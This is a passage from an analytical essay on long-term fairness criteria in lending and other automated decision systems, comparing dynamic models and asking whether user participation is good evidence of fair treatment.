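Another criterion is equal qualification rates, meaning that the same fraction of each group would, for example, repay a loan. Raab and Liu (2021), in *Unintended Selection*, define long-term fairness this way. They model a bank that serves several isolated communities with a single credit score threshold, which it resets at each step to maximize expected profit. People decide whether to become qualified by imitating successful members of their own community.

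Let q be a group's qualification rate. Its odds, q / (1 − q), then change as follows:

odds(t+1) = odds(t) × W1 / W0

W1 and W0 are the average success of qualified and unqualified people. Both depend on the bank's threshold, which is the same for everyone, so each step multiplies every group's odds of being qualified by the same number. If 60% of group A and 30% of group B are qualified, A's odds are 3.5 times B's, and that ratio stays the same at every later step.

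In the paper's simulation, the success scores are 1.0 for qualified people who get a loan and 0.5 for those who don't, and 5.5 for unqualified people who get a loan and 0.1 for those who don't. With these scores and two groups of equal size, the equations imply that the average qualification rate settles at about 43%. Groups that start at 60% and 30% end at about 58% and 28%. The gap in qualification rates stays at 30 points even though the bank meets a standard called equalized odds at every step, which means it approves qualified people at the same rate in both groups and does the same for unqualified people.

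The gap closes if both groups collapse. Suppose the multiplier W1 / W0 is 0.8 at every step. After 20 steps the qualification rates are 1.7% and 0.5%, and both approach zero in the limit. Raab and Liu call a state in which every group is at 0% or 100% a "trivial equilibrium", and exclude it by assuming that no group is ever completely qualified or unqualified.

That assumption rules out a rate of exactly zero, but not one that keeps approaching zero. In their simulation, the success scores prevent this. A person without a loan scores higher if qualified (0.5 against 0.1), so qualification spreads again once the bank is refusing nearly everyone. If becoming qualified takes effort or money, the opposite could easily be true. Swapping those two numbers makes qualification the less successful choice at every threshold the bank could set, and both groups then fall towards zero from any starting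 point. By the criterion of equal qualifications, this is a better result than rates of 58% and 28%, because the gap between the groups shrinks towards zero.

Raab and Liu propose to close the gap with feedback control, in which the bank shifts each group's threshold slightly, in proportion to the remaining gap. They designed the shifts to leave the average qualification rate unchanged. In the example, B would rise and A would fall by 15 points, so both groups would end at about 43%. If the average were 5%, the same method would bring both groups to 5%.

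### Rules that work when applied at every step

Short-sighted rules don't always lead to bad outcomes. Raab and Liu also simulate a "laissez-faire" bank, which uses the most profitable threshold for each group at each step. Each group develops independently of the other, and since the groups differ only in their starting points, both reach the same 43%. The bank violates demographic parity and equalized odds along the way, but the groups end up equal, which never happens when a bank uses a single threshold.

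An equal-treatment rule can succeed too if people respond differently. In their 2020 study of lenders and employers, Zhang and colleagues use this equation for a group's qualification rate:

q(t+1) = q(t) × g1 + (1 − q(t)) × g0

Here g1 is the fraction of qualified people who stay qualified, and g0 is the fraction of unqualified people who become qualified. Both depend on the decisions people receive. Suppose the chances of being qualified at the next step are:

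| | Approved | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified now | 90% | 60% |
| Unqualified now | 30% | 10% |

If the lender always approves 80% of qualified people and 20% of unqualified people in both groups, then g1 is 0.84 and g0 is 0.14. Both groups settle at 0.14 / (1 − 0.84 + 0.14), or about 47%. The gap shrinks by 30% per step, so groups that start at 60% and 30% are less than one point apart after ten steps.

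The lender uses equalized odds, which left the gap unchanged in Raab and Liu's model. The results differ because people become qualified in different ways. In Raab and Liu's model, people copy their neighbours, so members of a group with few qualified people have few qualified neighbours to copy. In the example above, a person's chance of being qualified next depends only on their own current qualification and the decision they receive, so a group's starting point gradually stops mattering.

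The groups must also react alike. If approved, qualified people in B had only a 70% chance of staying qualified, B would settle at about 30% and A at 47% under the same approval rates. Zhang and colleagues allow for such differences, and for the possibility that approval makes people less motivated to stay qualified, which helps explain why their results were mixed.

Two groups can have equal qualification rates that are both low. In the example, a lender that refused everyone would bring both groups to 20%. The rate stays above zero because the example assumes that unqualified people have some chance of becoming qualified even when refused, not because the criterion requires it. When Zhang and colleagues consider other interventions, they treat raising qualification rates and equalizing them as separate aims.

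### Fairness in a stationary state

Rateike, Valera and Forré (2023), in *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems*, let the operator choose the final state it wants. They look for a fixed policy that brings the population to a stationary state, where the distribution of people's features, such as credit scores, stays the same from one step to the next. The policy must maximize an objective while satisfying constraints on that state and conditions that make the population reach it from any starting point.

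Suppose there are only two credit scores, low and high. At each step, a fraction u of low scorers move up and a fraction d of high scorers move down. The proportion of high scorers settles at u / (u + d). Under one lending policy, u is 0.01 and d is 0.49, so 2% of people end with a high score. Under another, u is 0.3 and d is 0.1, so 75% do. If both groups respond alike, each policy leads to the same proportion of high scorers in each group, so both policies satisfy a constraint on the gap between groups. The choice between them then depends on the objective, and an operator that maximizes the average score would choose the second policy.

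The conditions for convergence give only weak protection against a joint collapse. One of them requires that people can eventually get from any score to any other. This means some high scorers always remain, but a population with only 2% high scorers can still meet the condition. That requirement fails if people who leave never come back, so the method's convergence guarantee doesn't cover participation when departures are permanent.

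Rateike and colleagues tried two targets on US credit score data, with assumed reactions to lending decisions. One maximizes profit while keeping the violation of equal opportunity small. The population reached the same final state from all ten random starting distributions. A comparison lender that retrained its model at every step under a fairness penalty achieved fairness by lending to everyone.

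The other target maximizes the proportion of people able to repay, as long as the lender doesn't lose money in the long run. It sets no limit on the gap between groups. When only approvals could change people's scores, the resulting policy was fairer than the first for about 40 steps and then became highly unfair. An operator that wants to avoid both collapse and disparity therefore needs to include both in its target.

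Like the planning methods in the previous section, this one depends on knowing how people respond to decisions. If no policy can meet the target, the operator has to change the target.

### Gaps, sums and the worst-off group in one simulator

Palit and colleagues compare relative and level goals in Eutopia, their lending simulator. A lender can pursue equality of outcome, measured by each group's average wealth, or equality of opportunity, measured by each group's approval rate among creditworthy applicants. For either measure, it can try to shrink the gap between men and women, raise the sum of the two figures, or raise the lower one. The lender also seeks profit, and it usually raises the weight on fairness while the fairness target is unmet and lowers it afterwards.

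The table shows averages over ten runs for lenders that account for applicants' responses. The final wealth gain of the group that gained less is calculated from the published gaps and the ratios of men's gains to women's.

| Lender's goal besides profit | Profit (millions) | Final wealth gap ($ thousands) | Smaller group gain ($ thousands) | Never got a loan: men, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth gap, adjusted weight | 1.30 | 72 | about 1,000 | 0%, 0% |
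| Wealth gap, fixed weight | 4.91 | 47 | 740 | 1%, 1% |
| Wealth of the poorer group | 1.27 | 3,082 | 350 | 0%, 0% |
| Sum of wealth | 4.72 | 1,956 | 315 | 6%, 0% |
| Approval gap | 7.44 | 1,087 | 360 | 24%, 21% |
| Lower approval rate | 6.71 | 208 | 850 | 26%, 15% |
| Sum of approval rates | 6.76 | 535 | 670 | 25%, 17% |
| None (refuse everyone) | 0 | 13 | 0 | 100%, 100% |

A lender that refuses everyone leaves the smallest wealth gap, $13,000, because the groups start that far apart and nobody's wealth changes. Under the fixed-weight rule the gap grows to $47,000, but women gain about $740,000 on average and men slightly more. Judging lenders only by the wealth gap would therefore favor the one that never lends. Lenders trained to shrink the gap don't behave this way because their training also rewards profit, just as Raab and colleagues' operator also wants users.

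Equal outcomes preserved two thirds of the maximum profit only with the fixed weight, under which the lender kept 4.91 million of a possible 7.50 million. With the adjusted weight, the lender kept 1.30 million, or 17%. The adjusted weight was at its upper limit about half the time, which made the lender approve about three quarters of all applications, including many risky ones.

The table also has some evidence for relative goals. The lender that tried to raise the poorer group's wealth did badly at it. Women began as the poorer group, and the lender gave them ten times as many loans as men. Men then fell far behind, and the lender never corrected this. Their gain of $350,000 is less than half of what the worse-off group gained under either wealth-gap rule. A lender that fully achieved the goal would have switched its attention to men, so the fault lies in the learning, not the goal. Palit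 and colleagues explain that the poorer-group goal gives a one-sided learning signal, which can vanish, whereas a penalty on the gap pushes back whichever group is ahead.

Equality of opportunity fails for a different reason, which is that it includes only people who apply. With the approval-gap goal, the share of women who got a loan in a given episode (200 decision steps) fell to 1.8% as women stopped applying, while the share of men rose to 12%. Measuring levels doesn't fix this, because the lender that tried to raise the lower approval rate could have met its target of 75% for both groups with a handful of applicants.

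The smallest gaps in the table are less certain than they look, because men finished ahead in some runs and women in others, and these differences partly cancel in the average. For the wealth-gap goal with an adjusted weight, the published gap is $72,000, but the average size of the gap in a single run was $252,000. When Palit and colleagues doubled the strength of people's response to lending, that average rose to about $1.2 million.

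### The price of fairness in one step and in many

An operator has a reason to be patient if fairness costs it a lot of profit at first but little later. *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (Jabbari and Wang, 2026) studies this tradeoff for an operator that selects people by a score, such as a lender using credit scores. Its fairness criterion requires the difference between two groups' average scores, after the selection has taken effect, to stay within a chosen tolerance. The price of fairness is the fraction of the best possible profit that the operator gives up, in the worst case, to meet the criterion. If the operator could earn $100,000 without the criterion and, in the worst case, $20,000 with it, the price is 80%.

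Suppose a repaid loan earns the lender 1 and raises the borrower's score by 10 points, while a default costs the lender 4 and lowers the score by 20. Lending is profitable on average if the borrower's chance of repaying is above 80%, and raises the score on average if that chance is above 67%. Jabbari and Wang would call a borrower with a 75% chance an investment candidate. The lender expects to lose 0.25 on the loan, but the borrower's score should rise by 2.5 points on average, which may make later loans profitable.

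For a single step, they prove that the price can come arbitrarily close to 100% as the tolerance shrinks, even if the groups start with almost identical scores. Suppose, for example, that everyone in group A has a 90% chance of success, everyone in B has a 50% chance, and the gap between their average scores already equals the tolerance. Lending to anyone in A would raise A's average, and lending to anyone in B would lower B's. Either would widen the gap, so the lender can satisfy the criterion only by refusing everyone, which leaves it with no earnings and makes the price 100%.

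Over many steps, the cost to the lender can be low. The lender invests in people whose scores are expected to rise, and as those scores climb towards the maximum, the profits from later loans outweigh the early losses. Jabbari and Wang prove two versions of this result. In a simulation with a million people and 100 steps, their investment policy reduced the gap and earned more in total than a policy that maximized immediate profit.

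The proofs depend heavily on their assumptions. In one version, everyone worth selecting must have a tiny chance of failure. With scores from 0 to 100, an advantage of 5 points for group A and a value of 10 for a constant that the theorem requires to be large, that chance can be at most 0.5%. At that rate, a loan is unprofitable on average only if a default costs more than 199 times what a success earns, so the lender would rarely have to accept a loss. In the other version, selection must raise every score by a whole number of points on average. The tolerance must also be wide enough to cover the scores of people whom the lender never selects because they would probably fail. The simulation is more encouraging, because the policy did well even though one of the assumptions did not hold.

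Jabbari and Wang's assumptions effectively rule out a joint collapse. Nobody leaves, people's scores don't change when the lender refuses them, the lender never selects people whose scores it expects to fall, and those it does select tend to improve. The criterion itself, though, would be met if both groups' average scores were zero.

### The answers compared

| Criterion | Satisfied if every group ends equally badly off? | What keeps the level up in the model |
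|---|---|---|
| Participation rates with low variance (Raab and colleagues) | Yes, even with no users | The operator benefits from having users |
| Equal qualification rates (Raab and Liu) | Yes | Success scores that make qualification worthwhile when loans are scarce |
| Equal qualification rates (Zhang and colleagues, 2020) | Yes | People's chances of becoming or staying qualified |
| Fair stationary state (Rateike and colleagues) | Yes if the target only limits a gap, no if it also sets a high enough minimum | The objective, such as maximum qualifications |
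| Small wealth gap (Palit and colleagues) | Yes, even with no loans | The lender's interest in profit, and wealth that cannot fall |
| Equal approval of creditworthy applicants (Palit and colleagues) | Yes, however few people apply | The lender's interest in profit |
| A minimum for the poorer group's wealth | No, if the minimum is high enough | The criterion itself |
| Small gap in average scores (Jabbari and Wang) | Yes | Selection that tends to raise scores |
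| Asymptotically fair participation (Chen and colleagues) | No | The criterion itself |

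## Whether staying shows fair treatment

Asymptotically fair participation measures fairness only if people stay when a system serves them well and leave when it doesn't. That assumption contains two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The behavioural claim is that errors and refusals make people leave. The welfare claim is that those who stay are well served and those who leave are not.

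### Observed departures

*Toward an Understanding of the Economics of Apologies* (Halperin, Ho and colleagues, 2019) used records from the ride-hailing company Uber to compare riders whose trips ran very late with matched riders who took the same kind of trip and arrived on time. The riders with the longest delays later spent 5–10% less with Uber.

The researchers then ran an experiment on 1.5 million riders who had just had one of the most delayed 5% of trips in their city, usually at least 10 to 15 minutes behind the app's estimate. Of the 186,584 who received neither an apology nor a coupon, 67% took another trip within seven days. A late ride is a wrong prediction by the app, but these riders reacted far more mildly than the simulated users of Chen and colleagues, most of whom leave after one mistake under the single-error rule. However, Uber's riders had taken about 130 earlier trips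 on average, and the experiment didn't include anyone who had already given up on the company. The study reports no results by race or sex.

A trial on the Japanese job-matching site Wantedly Visit tested whether better treatment keeps people. Ute, Ichimura and Saito (2026), in *Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable*, first found that job seekers with very few recent matches were much more likely to leave. Then, for four weeks in late 2025, they showed about 3,000 recruiters a ranking that gave extra exposure to people few recruiters had contacted, while a similar number saw the usual ranking. Across about 41,000 user observations, the odds of leaving were 4.3% lower with the new ranking. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published p-value of 0.128, runs from about 10% lower to 1% higher, so the true effect could be zero. People with few matches may have been less interested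 in the site to begin with, or the extra exposure may have brought them too few matches to matter. The trial compares people by their earlier exposure, not demographic group.

Refusals are more clearly associated with departures on Wikipedia, where experienced editors and automated tools can undo a newcomer's work. *Investigating Deletion in Wikipedia* (2013) cites a finding that people whose first edit creates an article are more than six times as likely to leave immediately if editors delete it. This comparison exaggerates the effect of deletion, because some deleted articles are advertisements or hoaxes whose creators probably never meant to stay. But according to *Beyond opening up the black box* (2017), by 2011 bots and people using semi-automated tools had also undone at least some edits by about 40% of newcomers who made good contributions. The paper links this to a fall in highly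 active editors from over 55,000 a month in 2007 to under 35,000 in 2012.

A milder form of control, used by some language editions, had much less effect: holding certain edits for review before publishing them. *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation* (2022) examined 17 editions and found that this lowered the rate at which newcomers returned by only an extremely small amount. These Wikipedia figures compare newcomers by what happened to their edits, so they can't show whether one social group left faster than another.

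People may also care about something other than the error itself. The Mendoza College of Business describes a study by Vamsi Kanuri of 422,953 customers of a large US bank over five years. Fraud victims tended to close their accounts if the bank couldn't tell them who was responsible. Participation can also stay the same when the quality of a service changes. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) reports two randomized trials with 200,000 users of Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours. In the second trial, people with the filter saw fewer offensive posts, but their number of visits over the next 60 days did not differ significantly from the control group's.

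None of these studies follows people who earn their living through a platform. For gig workers, such as drivers and couriers who take single jobs through an app, leaving is hard even to define, because a driver can keep accounts with two companies and move hours between them. If a pay cut leads a driver to reduce weekly hours with one company from 40 to 5, that company still counts the driver as one participant. Counting hours would show the drop, but hours can also rise when pay falls, because some people must work longer to cover the same bills.

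### Stated departures from speech recognition

In speech recognition, unequal error rates are much better documented than departures. Mojarad and Tang (2026), in *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, cite an earlier test in which five commercial recognizers made roughly twice as many errors for speakers of African American English as for other speakers saying the same words. In their own test of 10,036 utterances from 223 speakers, larger or better-trained models made fewer errors overall but did not consistently reduce the extra errors associated with two features of the dialect, including leaving out "is" in "she happy".

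Liang and Wassink (2026), in *This Wasn't Made for Me*, asked 215 speakers of under-represented dialects at four US sites what they do when a system fails to understand them. About half (49.8%) chose "stop using technology". The share ranged from 36% on the Gulf Coast to 80% in Tucson, where the sample was only 25 people, most of them Native American. All 215 had described themselves as regular users of voice technology, so many probably meant that they give up on a particular task or product. The sample did not include people who had abandoned the technology altogether, and the study had no comparison group of mainstream speakers. The autocomplete study by Hashimoto and colleagues also relied on what people said they would do.

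Repeating the request was more common than stopping, at 83%. At the three sites that offered the options, more than 70% of participants said they slow down or speak louder. One person described putting on "my white voice" for Siri, Apple's assistant. Users' recordings contain this adapted speech, so an operator that measures errors only on those recordings would underestimate how badly its system recognizes their ordinary speech.

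When an update makes a company's speech recognizer worse for some speakers, the company could observe how errors affect whether people leave. Metzger and colleagues found that the word error rate for a minority accent can rise by as much as 65 percentage points from one generation of systems to the next. They compared systems from different developers, so a single product might never change that much. But even after a smaller increase in errors, the company could check whether usage among speakers with the affected accent fell relative to everyone else's.

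### People who never apply

Discouraged borrowers want credit but don't apply because they expect a refusal, so they drop out before a lender makes any decision about them. In a national survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, their share reached 8.5% in February 2025, the highest since the survey began in 2013, as Fortune (2025) reported. It was 8% that October, when refusals reached a record 24.8% of applications, according to EMARKETER's *Rejection rates for new credit access tick upward* (2025). By June 2026 the refusal rate had fallen to 16.1%, and the New York Fed's *SCE Credit Access Survey* (2026) put application rates at their highest since October 2021. We would expect this pattern if refusals deter applicants. But economic conditions affect both applications and refusals, and the refusal rate itself depends on who applies, so the national figures can't establish a cause.

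Discouraged borrowers act on what they believe a lender would do, and they may be wrong. In *Discouragement in Consumer Credit Markets*, Ladeira (2023) used the same survey, with about 12,000 household heads from 2014 to 2021, and estimated from applicants' records that 44% of discouraged borrowers would have been approved for a credit card. Discouraged borrowers were also more likely than applicants to have old information about their credit scores. A lender that becomes fairer may wait years for these people to return, because they don't know their chances have improved.

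Ladeira found no differences in discouragement by race or sex after accounting for the credit score people thought they had. A group could still contain many more discouraged borrowers if its members have lower scores or underestimate their scores more often.

Discouragement keeps a much larger share of Black-owned than White-owned small businesses from applying for financing. The Federal Reserve Banks' *2026 Firms in Focus* (2026) covers an autumn 2025 survey of US employers with fewer than 500 staff. The National Bankers Association reports that among firms that did not apply, discouragement was the main reason for 32% of Black-owned firms, 21% of Hispanic-owned firms and 8% of White-owned firms. In the unweighted sample, 240 of 712 Black-owned firms and 1,933 of 4,673 White-owned firms gave a reason for not applying, so discouraged firms were roughly 11% of all Black-owned firms and 3%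 of all White-owned firms.

The same counts suggest that Black-owned firms were more likely than White-owned firms to apply, but also more likely to be discouraged. This may be because more of them needed financing. The discouragement would show up in the participation rate among firms that need financing, but not in the rate among all firms.

Data on household credit provide direct evidence against a simple link between refusals and departures. The Federal Reserve's *Credit* (2026) reports that Black and White adults applied for credit at similar rates in 2025, but 54% of Black applicants said that a lender had refused them or approved less than they asked for, more than twice the rate for White applicants. Large gaps have persisted for over a decade. People may keep applying after refusals because they need the money, so bad treatment doesn't reliably produce departures that an operator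 can count.

### Four people whom participation misclassifies

Even if people always responded to how a system treated them, staying would show only that they preferred it to their alternatives. In the model that Halperin and colleagues use, a customer stays with a firm if they believe it is better than the outside option, such as a rival or public transport. Their welfare depends on what they actually get, which may differ from what they believed.

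The table applies this rule to four hypothetical people, scored on a scale where 10 is excellent and anything below 0 is harmful.

| Person | Expects here | Expects elsewhere | Participation records | A welfare measure records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has no alternative | 2 | 0 | Stays | Poor service, worth 2 |
| Stays through habit or manipulation | 7 | 5 | Stays | Gets 3, but could get 5 elsewhere |
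| Finds a better rival | 7 | 9 | Leaves | Gets 9 from the rival |
| Is rightly refused a ruinous loan | 0 | 1 | Leaves | Ends with 1, but would have had −8 with the loan |

A monopoly could satisfy asymptotically fair participation with service worth 2 to everyone, as long as going without was worse. Gig workers who can't take their ratings to another platform can face a milder version of this, because leaving means starting again without a reputation. In consumer credit, the New York Fed found that refusal rates rose in 2024 while the share of people voluntarily closing accounts fell to its lowest on record. People may have kept accounts they disliked because they doubted they could get new ones.

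High participation can be a sign that people have few good options. The Federal Reserve asked about high-cost loans and about Buy Now, Pay Later, which splits a purchase into a few payments, often without interest.

| | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used a payday, pawn, auto title or tax refund loan | 4% | 15% | 11% | 3% |
| Used Buy Now, Pay Later | 12% | 29% | 26% | 11% |
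| Paid late, among Buy Now, Pay Later users | 21% | 32% | 26% | 16% |

Black adults use both kinds of lender at the highest rates, but that doesn't by itself show that the lenders serve them best. Black users of Buy Now, Pay Later were also the most likely to pay late. Among users with family incomes below $25,000, 40% said their main reason for using it was that they couldn't otherwise afford the purchase, compared with 15% of those with incomes of $100,000 or more.

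People can also keep using a service out of habit, even when it doesn't benefit them. *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (2024) gives the example of a user with a neutral level of interest who has a 60% chance of opening an app on any day. If they skip a day, their chance of opening it the next day halves, because a rival may have captured their attention. The operator therefore has a reason to prevent breaks in use, whether or not the user benefits from another visit. The model classes a user with a high enough level of interest as addicted, but a participation rate counts them only as present.

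Experiments show how hard it is to separate habit from value. In *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025), users who lost personalized recommendations saw less toxic content but also used the platform less. The paper concludes that they valued personalization because it saved them searching. That is plausible, but use would also have fallen if personalization had been feeding a habit they would rather not have. Payments can also keep people using a service without improving it. In the Uber experiment, a $5 coupon raised the share of riders who took another trip within a week from 67.4% to 68.0%. The coupon was worth something to the riders, so this isn't manipulation, but the increase is not evidence that their later rides were more punctual or otherwise better.

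The opposite mistake occurs when people leave for something better. Suppose groups A and B have 6,000 and 4,000 users, and all of them move to a rival that makes half as many errors. Participation in the old service collapses in both groups, although everyone is better off. If each person uses only one service at a time, two rivals can't both achieve full participation, even if each serves its own users perfectly. Full participation is therefore a better criterion for a whole market, or for a service without competitors, than for one company among several.

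Refusing a loan that would ruin the borrower protects them, but the effect on participation depends on how applicants are assumed to respond. Chen and colleagues assume that a correctly refused applicant stays because the decision was correct, while Dankloff and colleagues assume that the applicant leaves. The Wikipedia evidence favours the second assumption. *Who Benefits from Wikipedia's Growth Mentorship?* (2026) cites research by Halfaker, Kittur and Riedl showing that newcomers were less likely to stay after experienced editors undid their work, even when the editors were right. A lender that wanted to maximize participation might therefore approve harmful loans to keep its applicants.

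It is also hard to know which refusals help people. A loan might get someone through an emergency even if they can't repay it, so correctly predicting default isn't enough to show that a refusal would help. Ladeira estimates that 56% of discouraged borrowers would probably have been refused a credit card. By not applying, they avoided the small drop in credit score that an application often causes, but this doesn't show how they would have fared with the card.

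### When participation is a useful proxy

Participation still has practical advantages over a direct measure of welfare. An operator can see who logs in or applies without first deciding what counts as a good life or a good loan. The operator can also count people whose outcomes it never observes, such as rejected applicants who would have repaid their loans.

Participation also reflects people's own judgement, which may take into account things the operator hasn't thought to measure. Kanuri's bank customers, for instance, cared about who was responsible for the fraud, which a record of their financial losses would not show. An outside expert who overrode their decision to leave might be wrong about what mattered to them.

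Departures are worth counting even when leaving does no harm, because an operator learns little about people who have gone. When participation falls, the operator therefore has reason to distrust its other measures until it finds out who left.

Staying is reasonable evidence of good service if people can judge the quality quickly, leave easily and choose among decent alternatives, and if using the service doesn't make them dependent on it. Dictation software for people who can also type nearly meets these conditions, but a payday lender or the only bank in a town does not. Leaving is reasonable evidence of bad service only if people left for some reason other than finding something better, no longer needing the service or being refused something that would have harmed them.

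Groups can be compared only if these conditions hold to a similar degree in each. Suppose a speech recognizer gets 20% of words wrong for both groups A and B, but many people in B have a disability that makes typing difficult. If 60% of A and 90% of B keep using it, the difference reflects how much B depends on the recognizer, not that it serves B better.

Measuring outcomes can reveal poor service among people who stay. A lender can track late payments, fees and debts as well as applications. A speech company can count repeated requests and test its recognizer on recordings of natural conversation. Such tests are not yet routine for all accents. Metzger and colleagues found 61 benchmark evaluations in developers' technical reports for the systems they studied, and only 12 of those evaluations covered accent diversity in any way.

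Recording why people leave helps to distinguish harm from a change of need or a move to a rival. Wikipedia's former MoodBar feature let newcomers report how their editing was going and receive replies from experienced editors. *Who Benefits from Wikipedia's Growth Mentorship?* cites a study in which MoodBar slightly increased retention, so asking about problems may also help to solve them. In lending, records should also distinguish customers who leave by choice from those whose accounts the lender closes. Derby (2026) reported for Reuters in March that closures by lenders had reached a record high over the previous year, even as refusals fell and applications rose.

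Finally, an operator needs to know what alternatives people have. It can ask those who leave where they went, and a lender can check whether the people it refused borrowed elsewhere and at what price. For those who stay, a more direct test is to make leaving easier, for example by letting gig workers take their ratings to another platform. If many then leave for better pay, they had stayed partly because it was hard to leave.
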